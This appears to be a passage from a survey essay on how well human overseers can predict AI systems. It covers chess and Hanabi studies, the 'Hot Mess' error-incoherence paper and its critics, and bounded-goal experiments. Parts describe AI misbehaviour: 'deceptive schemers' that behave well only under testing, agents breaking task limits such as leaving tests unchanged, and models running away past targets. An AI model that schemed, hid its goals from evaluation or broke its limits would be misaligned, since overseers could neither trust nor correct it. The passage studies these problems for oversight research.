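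Only Maia can imitate a chosen level of skill. Each version is most accurate for players close to the level it learned from, and less accurate for stronger and weaker players. Maia chooses its moves without searching ahead. When the researchers added a little search, it matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often.

Later systems extend this work. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's separate versions with a single model for all skill levels, partly to make its predictions for neighbouring levels consistent. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

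In all of this work a machine predicts people, so none of it tests how well people predict a machine. The figures do imply that a player who expected Stockfish to choose the same move they would choose would be right about four times in ten for the deepest version in the table, and no more often for the shallower ones. Many players could probably do better than this crude method, for example by expecting an engine to find captures that they would miss.

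The chess data also support part of the case for maximizers. Maia and Leela both matched human moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best, as when a player can recapture a piece. When one option is clearly best, strong and weak players will often both choose it, so an observer can predict the move without knowing how strong the player is.

### Working with a partner in Hanabi

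Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers often use to study how people work with machines. In the two-player version, the partners build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only by giving a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. The highest possible score is 25.

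A hint can carry more information than its literal meaning if the partners share a code. Pointing out one red card might mean "play this now". An agent that trains with copies of itself can develop codes that work very well but nobody else understands. One such agent, SAD, averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with partners it hadn't trained with. Here too, the goal leaves too many actions open. If eight codes work equally well, someone who knows their partner wants 25 points still has 3 bits of uncertainty about which code the partner is using.

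Siu, Peña and colleagues compared two AI partners in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned by trial and error, with a training method meant to prevent private codes. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

The researchers found no significant difference in the scores, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, said they understood it better and considered it the better player. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 out of 75 over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

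The 10 less experienced players rated the two agents about the same, while the 19 experienced ones rated Other-Play much lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which doesn't work when they can't read their partner's play. One participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is", after Other-Play kept ignoring their hints.

This study measured "predictability" by asking people whether the agent was a reliable teammate, not by asking them to predict what either agent would do next. Someone might call a partner unreliable because it plays badly, so the results don't show that people can predict rule-followers better.

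*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers discarded the first game of each set as practice. The teamwork rating was the sum of the answers to six questions. One question was whether the agent was predictable, but again nobody made a forecast.

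The team's score correlated only weakly with this rating, at 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random. Differences in score therefore account for about 12% of the variation in ratings, or 4% without that agent.

Apparent irrationality did more harm. The researchers counted how often each agent discarded a card that it should have known it could play, which is never the best move in the short run. Leaving out the random agent, they estimate that each additional percentage point of this mistake goes with a teamwork rating 9 points lower, on a scale of about 35. This is an extrapolation, because the other agents made the mistake on at most 0.5% of turns in games with other machines. There is better evidence from how people used a button that they could press when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card,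 the agent should have known that the card was unplayable.

A move can also look irrational because it is too good. Siu and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Observers first thought the move was a mistake and later saw that it had won the game. A partner who never sees the benefit of such a move, or doesn't connect it to the move, may trust the agent less as a result.

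The 2025 results suggest that people don't simply prefer rule-based partners to learning ones, or weak partners to strong ones. People gave some of the highest ratings to "off-belief" agents, which learn by trial and error but base their play on what the game reveals instead of on private codes. One of these agents scored 24.2 when playing with a copy of itself, the highest such score of the eight. The weakest partner, which moved at random, got the lowest rating.

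With the random agent excluded, people also gave higher ratings to agents that used a wider variety of moves. An agent that discarded a card every turn would be perfectly predictable, but no one would want it as a partner. Siu and colleagues expect the opposite preference in some other jobs, such as manufacturing, where people may want a machine to do the same thing every time.

### Copying people and then departing from them

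*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an agent, Cyclone, that did well on the second measure, success in working together. Cyclone scores each possible move on 12 features that human players care about, such as the chance of playing a useful card. Kantack first adjusted the weights on these features to make Cyclone choose the same moves Kantack had made in 376 decisions. The closest version made the same choice in 64% of them.

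Kantack then paired this copy with a second version of the agent, and adjusted the second version's weights to raise the pair's score. The adjusted version played less like a human but was a better partner for people. In a contest with seven agents and 21 people who had never played with them, it averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than an off-belief agent. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average about 17.

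So the agent most like a person was not the best partner for a person. A good partner may need to make up for human weaknesses instead of sharing them. These scores show how well people played with Cyclone, which they could have done without being able to predict its moves. For example, a person who knows only that a hinted card is safe to play can score well without knowing which hint will come next.

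More recent work still relies on what people report. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its studies, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. This design would suit a forecasting experiment because the same people meet all three kinds of partner. The researchers would only need to stop the game occasionally and ask participants to predict their partner's next move.

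### Predictable and legible motion

In robotics, a machine's motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. Siu and colleagues attribute this distinction to a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who argue that the two can conflict and that legibility matters more when a person and a robot work closely together.

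Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups standing side by side. It can start by moving straight ahead, or it can swing out to the left or right. The table shows how likely an observer thinks each first move is, given each goal.

| Start of the movement | If the goal is the left cup | If the goal is the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 80% | 80% |
| Swing to the right | 2% | 18% |
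| Swing to the left | 18% | 2% |

If an observer knows that the robot wants the cup on the right, a straight start is more predictable, with 0.32 bits of surprise compared with 2.47 bits for a swing to the right. But an observer who doesn't know the goal, and thinks both cups equally likely, learns nothing about it from the straight start and will still have 1 bit of surprise on finding out which cup it was. After a swing to the right, that observer can be 90% sure that the robot wants the cup on the right, and will have only 0.15 bits of surprise if it does.

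An overseer who chose the system's goal should want predictable behaviour, because anything unusual then suggests a fault. But an overseer who isn't sure what goal the system has learned may prefer behaviour that reveals the goal early, while there is still time to step in.

A robot that maximizes speed must take the fastest path. People who know its goal and the layout of the table can predict that path, but anyone else may find it impossible to tell what the robot is reaching for. A robot with a bounded goal, such as picking up the cup within three seconds, can use the spare time to swing outward and make its target clearer. The bounded goal allows the robot to move legibly and still succeed, but doesn't ensure that it will move that way. SatisfIA's designers want to use this same freedom to make their agents safer.

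A planner can also give up some efficiency to match what people expect. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading bay in 100 seconds by the main aisle or 80 seconds by a back route. The staff think there is a 90% chance it will take the main aisle and a 10% chance it will take the back route. Taking the main aisle would then give 0.15 bits of surprise and taking the back route 3.32, a difference of 3.17 bits. A planner that minimizes time plus a penalty for surprise will choose the main aisle if the penalty is more than about 6.3 seconds per bit.

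To do this, the planner needs an accurate model of the staff's expectations, which can change. If the robot always takes the main aisle, the staff will soon expect it to and find the back route even more surprising, though they might have learned to expect the back route if the robot had taken it from the start. Some of the benefit of matching expectations is therefore temporary, and matters most in the first weeks or for visitors.

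### Forecasting moves on a grid

A few studies do ask people to make forecasts. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten short programs to play a simple computer game in which a player walks around a grid and can carry coloured blocks. Some programs repeat a routine, such as walking up until they hit a wall and then down again. Others pursue a goal, such as finding a green block and carrying it to a corner by the shortest route.

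The researchers then asked 10 people to act out the same ten behaviours without seeing the programs. In a separate study, 25 people watched the first 20 moves of one of these human players and predicted the next five. In another, people did the same for the programs.

Jha and colleagues compared people with their forecasting algorithm, which writes many small programs that could explain what it has observed and favours those that fit best. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, though with only 25 forecasters they could easily have missed a moderate one. The algorithm did better on some repetitive routines. People did better at forecasting players who pursued a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to one corner, and at forecasting a clockwise patrol.

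This fits Dennett's idea that people predict an agent by asking what it ought to do. But the study compares people with an algorithm, so people might be better than the algorithm at forecasting goal-directed players and still find routines easier to predict. The study also doesn't include a maximizer and a satisficer with the same goal, so we can't learn from it which one people would predict better.

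When forecasting several steps ahead with its best settings, the algorithm was right about 52% of the time for the programs and 33% for the people acting out the same behaviours. Random guessing among the six possible actions at each step would be right 17% of the time. People stray from a script, which makes them harder to forecast. An overseer who wants the most predictable system might do better with one that follows a rule exactly than with one that follows it as a person would.

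### Forecasting language models

The research on language models began with a different kind of prediction, whether a model will be right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person whether the model had answered another question correctly, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these pairs of estimates, covering 79 kinds of task from mathematics to law.

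Most randomly chosen pairs didn't change people's minds. When people did generalize, they followed fairly regular patterns, and they reacted more to a wrong answer than to a right one. If a model failed an easy question, they doubted it would get a hard one right. But models fail in different patterns. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong.

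Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate these human estimates, then used it to score how well eight models met people's expectations. They varied how much a wrong answer counted. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who will rely on a model if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but lowest, at 0.379, for a user who requires 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

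The second result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would have been in the wrong answers. The eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people would have given the wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model they came from. People were badly overconfident about all eight models, and only slightly more so about GPT-4. All eight are also far weaker than current models.

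Predicting whether an answer will be correct is different from predicting what it will be. If a model always gets a question wrong in the same way, someone who knows the mistake can predict its answer.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well people predict GPT-4's answers. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. In the second phase, people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

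People were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. The gain is 14 more correct forecasts out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such a rise in confidence can make forecasts worse. If someone is right 63.4% of the time but gives each forecast a 90% probability, their average surprise is 1.31 bits, more than the 1 bit they would get by giving every forecast a 50% probability.

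Accuracy depended heavily on how the question had changed. When the researchers replaced a word like "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time without explanations. When the new question reversed an assumption, such as by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, they were right only 36% of the time. Many people expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. This works well for small changes but badly for important ones, where an overseer most needs accurate predictions.

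An algorithm can do much better, at least on some questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single inferred belief can explain a model's answers and decisions. The researchers estimate the belief from a model's answers about how probable something is, then use it to predict decisions they held back. They also estimate the belief from decisions and use it to predict answers. For highly capable models, these predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in three domains.

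In a harder test, the researchers predicted families of decisions not used to estimate the belief, such as whether a model would accept a bet at various odds. For less capable models, these predictions were significantly less accurate than the original ones. This supports the view that more rational agents are easier to predict, because one belief then accounts for many of their decisions. But the forecaster here is a statistical model with many answers to learn from. A person who has seen one answer and one explanation may gain nothing from the tested model's consistency. Variation in a model's answers from run to run also limits both kinds of forecaster.

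### Separating limitation from familiarity

Restricting a chess engine's search made it weaker but no more human-like, and an early version of Leela was the weakest and least human-like engine. Training on human games did make engines play more like humans. In Hanabi, experts objected to a partner that broke their conventions, but novices, who had fewer conventions to break, did not. These results suggest that familiarity helps people more than limitation does, and that a limited machine is easier to predict only if its limits resemble our own. But the chess results concern how closely engines resemble human players, and the Hanabi results concern whether people liked their partner, so neither shows that people predict familiar machines more accurately.

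None of these studies asks people to forecast a maximizer, a satisficer and a quantilizer on the same task. Chess would be a good place to try, because the parts already exist. Stockfish can rate every move, and a model like Maia can supply a base distribution of human moves. Suppose that in some position there are four reasonable moves:

| Move | Share of human players who choose it | Chance of winning afterwards |
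|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 15% | 65% |
| D, a queen sacrifice | 5% | 80% |

A maximizer plays D. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of human play, which is all of D and a third of C, so it plays each half the time. A satisficer that accepts any move with at least a 55% chance of winning accepts all four, so it plays whichever it examines first. The next table gives the average surprise for someone who forecasts from human habits and for someone who knows the agent's design and the figures above. It includes two satisficers that differ only in which move they examine first.

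| Agent | Forecasting from human habits | Knowing the design and the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like player | 1.65 bits | 1.65 bits |
| Satisficer that starts with the most common human move | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Satisficer that happens to start with C | 2.74 bits | 0 bits |
| Quantilizer | 3.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Maximizer | 4.32 bits | 0 bits |

The two satisficers are equally limited, so the 1.74-bit gap between them comes entirely from familiarity. The human-like player is the second easiest to predict from habit but the hardest for someone who knows how each agent works. Real people would fall somewhere between the two columns, and the experiment would measure where. By Vinge's principle, they can't reach zero bits for the maximizer unless they play as well as Stockfish.

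The researchers would average over thousands of positions and ask people for probabilities instead of single guesses, so they could score the forecasts in bits. They should ask separately about the next move, the result of the game, and whether the agent will do something drastic, such as giving up its queen. The maximizer might be the hardest agent to predict on its next move and the easiest on the result. Some participants should know only the agent's goal, some its design, and some should first watch it play 50 games.

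Researchers could test bounded goals directly by adding an agent that is as strong as the maximizer and searches just as hard, but counts a draw as equal to a win. If people found this agent harder to predict than the ordinary maximizer, the reason would have to be its goal. If the researchers also asked people which agent they liked best and had them play alongside each one, they could see for the first time how closely preference, teamwork and correct prediction are related.

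## Whether language models keep to bounded goals and err consistently

A programmer can make a chess agent count a draw as equal to a win by changing a few lines of code. An overseer using a language model usually has to state a bounded goal in words and can't be sure the model will keep to it. The model's output is also partly random, so the model may act differently each time it gets the same instructions.

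An overseer can correct for a mistake that always recurs. If a purchasing model misreads a different supplier's price list each time, knowing its past mistakes helps the overseer much less.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent language models' mistakes are. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and tests a suggestion by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) that as systems become more intelligent, they become more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. If he is right, the failures of advanced AI systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

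The researchers use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that a model repeats across runs, and variance is error that changes from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from inconsistency.

We can write each answer to a four-option multiple-choice question as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one, which is 0 if the model is right and 2 if it is wrong. We ask the model the same question many times and average its answers. Bias² is the squared distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to the average answer.

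| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Uncertainty about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Each option 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while the total error falls. A model that improves from 50% to 90% correct makes a fifth as many errors and its answers are easier to predict, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because its bias² falls faster than its variance. The model that guesses at random is the hardest of the four to predict, though its error-incoherence is only 0.5. An overseer can't use error-incoherence alone to judge how predictable a model is.

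Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of this calculation based on the KL divergence. They also tried squared errors, as in the table, and a count of right and wrong answers, and got similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that are far weaker than current ones. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software, where the error was based on how many automated tests their code failed. Unless noted otherwise, the researchers collected at least 30 responses to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt each time, so some of the variance comes from the prompt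 rather than from randomness in the model.

Their firmest finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. This held for every model and kind of task they measured. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain much of the pattern. To account for this, they also compared responses to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer responses had clearly higher error-incoherence but were about equally accurate.

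When a model reasons for unusually long, an overseer therefore has little reason to think its answer is more likely to be wrong. But if the answer is wrong, the mistake is less likely to be the model's usual one. The comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning makes errors inconsistent. Some wrong answers may be plausible only after a long argument, in which case long responses would contain a wider range of mistakes whichever model wrote them. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

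The effect of model size is less clear. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

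Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected from theory, while the bias stayed the same. For the random guesser in the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. The averaged answer would be much easier to forecast, but it would still give the correct option only about a quarter of the weight.

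Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impossible when a model acts in the world. An overseer can compare ten draft orders from a purchasing model, but can't place all ten and then undo nine.

### Models that imitate an optimizer

The researchers also trained small models to behave like a maximizer. They used a mathematical function shaped like a bowl, 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. A simple program moved down the bowl from random starting points, always taking a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The models learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as digits. Each model then had to move down the bowl using only its own predictions.

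Larger models got closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so a growing share of the remaining error came from differences between walks. Error-incoherence also rose with every step. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this is also true of language models, knowing a model's goal will help an overseer forecast its average result more than the result of any one run.

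The online essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that the small models had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing the wrong goal. If this is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a very capable system would have the right goal.

The bowl has only one lowest point, and nearly all the other tasks had equally clear targets, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass. The researchers divide bias into a model's consistent departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its designers wanted. They think this gap was negligible in their tasks, but where designers have specified the objective badly, they expect it to account for most of the error as models become more capable. The racing boat that circled in a lagoon is an example, since it made the same mistake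 every lap and got better at making it.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

RobertM mainly objects that the paper's first version called its measure simply "incoherence", which readers would take to mean confused behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by that measure, although it would hardly ever make an error. RobertM sees no reason to rule out such a model pursuing goals harmful to people. Another reader pointed out that random play is the best strategy in some games, such as matching pennies, so the measure could count excellent play as noise.

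A member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also listed two other meanings of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy passages in the blog post that accompanied the paper, but defended the research. He thinks a model with high error-incoherence would be safer than one with the same amount of consistent error, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from run to run and over time. He also expects measurements on small models to predict the failures of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do.

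RobertM also objected that the paper leaves out "deceptive schemers", models that behave well during testing and pursue a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if researchers measure the model while it pursues its hidden goal, but they will miss both the bias and the goal if they measure it only while it is behaving well.

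The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported a link between error-incoherence and task length, and mainly disputes the claims about model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent".

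An essay, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, an overseer who knew a model's error-incoherence would still not know what to fix.

### Whether newer models repeat their mistakes

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports an apparently opposite result. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the same model's answers in both modes. Models of two sizes answered questions from five tests, with each question repeated eight times. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers would match.

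Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Althoubi also repeated the comparison using only problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. This was possible in nine cases, and the chance rose in all of them. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems on which a model gave fewer than four right answers out of eight fell from 37% to 14%.

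The two papers can both be right. Althoubi looks only at wrong answers, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong ones. For example, a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Althoubi also compares some reasoning with none, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare long reasoning with short. For an overseer, Althoubi's result means that a reasoning model's mistakes are fewer and easier to guess, but that several runs are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

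Some studies of models released in 2026 also find that errors recur. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. After an error on one set, GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the other as it was after a correct answer, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The researchers conclude that most of the errors came from false beliefs rather than chance.

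That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures alone, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers nine questions in ten correctly and has a 50% chance of getting the tenth right on each attempt. If it gets a question wrong once, it has a 50% chance of getting the same question wrong again, compared with 2.6% if its first answer was correct. The ratio is 19, higher than for any model in the study, even though every error is random.

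*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) has stronger evidence, because it checks whether models repeated the same wrong answers. Models had to follow tangled lines in a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When GPT-5.4 failed on the same picture in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time. Chance could hardly produce that much agreement, because there are so many possible sequences.

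How often an error recurs can depend on its cause. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models on data analysis, running every task three times. Data-science failures happened in all three runs 52% of the time, reasoning failures 36%, and faults with a tool or program only 8%. Rerunning the task would therefore often solve a tool problem, but an overseer should expect many data-science mistakes to recur.

The most recent figures are for coding. In October 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). Engineers wrote the tasks and a marking scheme that gave partial credit. The table shows four of the models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task, averaged over all tasks.

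| Model | Average score | Spread between runs | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.6 points | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 7.3 points | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 16.9 points | 25 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 10.1 points | 4 | 0 |

The two best models had similar average scores, but GPT-6 Astra's runs varied about half as much as those of Claude Opus 5.5. An overseer could forecast a single run of GPT-6 Astra more accurately, but might still choose Claude Opus 5.5 if they could check several attempts and keep the best. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable runs of the seven models but the steadiest average over the whole benchmark, because the differences cancelled out across tasks, much as they did for Becker's random shoppers.

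A model whose scores vary little may still make different mistakes from run to run, since two runs can lose the same number of points for different reasons. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that, for any one model, the number of steps in a run had almost no relation to the run's score, but they didn't report whether longer runs varied more.

Researchers disagree about how quickly reliability is improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solve the tasks within their reach more often in repeated runs, on every benchmark except one about health. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from earlier that year, found only modest gains and low consistency even in the best models of the time. The agents it tested tended to take the same types of action in every run, but in a different order. An overseer could more accurately predict which tools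 such an agent would use than when it would use them.

An agent may also go wrong slowly enough for someone to notice. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by models from 11 families. In successful runs on a task, the models tended to use tools in similar ways, and in failed runs they moved away from this pattern gradually rather than through a single early mistake. A monitor that checks for departures from the usual pattern could step in before the agent had strayed far from it.

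### Holding two quantities at a target

None of these studies gave models a bounded goal, one that limits how much of something to seek. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave such a goal to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task was based on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. The model had to keep a quantity close to a target of 100 while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. At each step the model chose how much to add. If the quantity was too high, the model had to add nothing and wait. It saw the current quantity and a reward that shrank as the quantity moved away from the target in either direction.

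Both models attempted the task ten times, for 100 steps each time. They usually succeeded when they had to hold one quantity at its target. When they had to hold two independent quantities at their targets, both models frequently let one grow far beyond its target.

In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second even when it was already too high. By the end, the second quantity was 227 above its target. In another run, the second quantity was already more than 300 above its target at step 31, and the model added 15. It then added 20, 25 and 30, and kept raising the amount by 5, pausing a few times to add to the first quantity. At step 99 it added 325, which left the second quantity almost 11,000 above its target and the first 6 below.

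Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates, and say that their examples are not a comparison of the two models. Ten runs would give only a rough estimate anyway. If one of the ten failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would also hide the failures, because they start at different steps and can affect either quantity.

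They suggest several possible causes. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, or training by trial and error may have taught it that more is usually better. It may also act as if a gain on one goal could always make up for a loss on the other.

The extreme run fits copying better than maximizing. The reward fell as the second quantity rose, so the model was not maximizing its reward. A model maximizing the second quantity would have had no reason to add only 15 at step 31, when it could evidently add 325. The run also differs from the theoretical case in which a satisficer becomes a maximizer to meet its threshold, because this model was already failing to meet its target.

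### Abandoning a limit and acting erratically within it

A model can also behave oddly while keeping to its bounded goal. In one run of the same task, Claude 3.5 Haiku settled into adding only 0 or 7, though other amounts would have worked better. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, the second quantity drifted as much as 15 from its target but didn't keep moving further away.

The two failures are hard to predict in different ways. An overseer of the Haiku run could not easily predict whether the next amount would be 0 or 7 (up to 1 bit of uncertainty), but could expect the quantity to stay roughly where it should be. In GPT-4o mini's extreme run, the next amount was easy to predict once the pattern had started, because it was usually 5 more than the last, but it was hard to predict whether and when the pattern would start. Pihlakas and colleagues found that once a model began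 to fail this way, it usually didn't recover.

An alarm outside the model can deal with this without a forecast. An alarm set to sound whenever a quantity was more than 20 above its target would have caught the extreme run by step 10 and the other GPT-4o mini run by step 48, when the excess was only 24 in each case. It would not have sounded for Haiku's odd but harmless habit. An overseer who watched only for unusual actions might have flagged Haiku's habit and missed the GPT-4o mini runs, because adding 5 more each time looks orderly.

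Error-incoherence can't separate these failures either. Suppose a model holds a quantity exactly at its target in nine runs out of ten and overshoots by 200 in the tenth. The average overshoot is 20, so the bias² is 400. The average squared error is 4,000, which leaves a variance of 3,600 and an error-incoherence of 0.9. Most of the error comes from inconsistency between runs, yet in the bad run the model may have pushed steadily in one direction from start to finish. Hägele's team had not studied how similar errors are within a run. A model with high error-incoherence may therefore still pursue something single-mindedly once it starts.

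### Later tests of limits

Both models tested in BioBlue are now very old, and their failures may not carry over to current ones. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a 2025 study that tested another kind of limit by having language models play slot machines. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes, so a target that a model sets for itself may restrain it very little.

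*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to keep waiting instead of eating, a limit that an agent can break only once. Among the agents that gave in, those that included more reasoning in their explanations were also more likely to contradict themselves by arguing for both waiting and eating. Agents that held out longer before failing gave more elaborate arguments. An overseer who took careful reasoning as a sign that an agent would keep to its limit could be misled.

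A model may also break a limit because it no longer has the instruction. Agents on long tasks often compress the record of their earlier work to make room for more. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on these agents, describes evidence that this can delete safety rules given at the start, because a rule that hasn't mattered yet looks irrelevant to the task. The agent may behave perfectly until it first needs the rule. Repeating the limit after each compression would address this cause, but would not stop a model from copying its own mistakes.

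Vrdoljak and colleagues set strict limits in 14 of the 100 coding tasks they gave to models of late 2026. A run on these tasks scored zero if it broke a condition that the project's maintainers would insist on, such as leaving the existing tests unchanged. Models failed such a condition in 80 runs, about 16% of the runs on those tasks. Some of these failures may be ordinary programming mistakes, because another condition was that the existing tests must still pass.

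On one of the 100 tasks, about how to cancel jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 76%. An overseer who had seen Claude Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.6 fail once could have predicted that model's other four failures. Someone who knew only that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score would probably have expected it to succeed.
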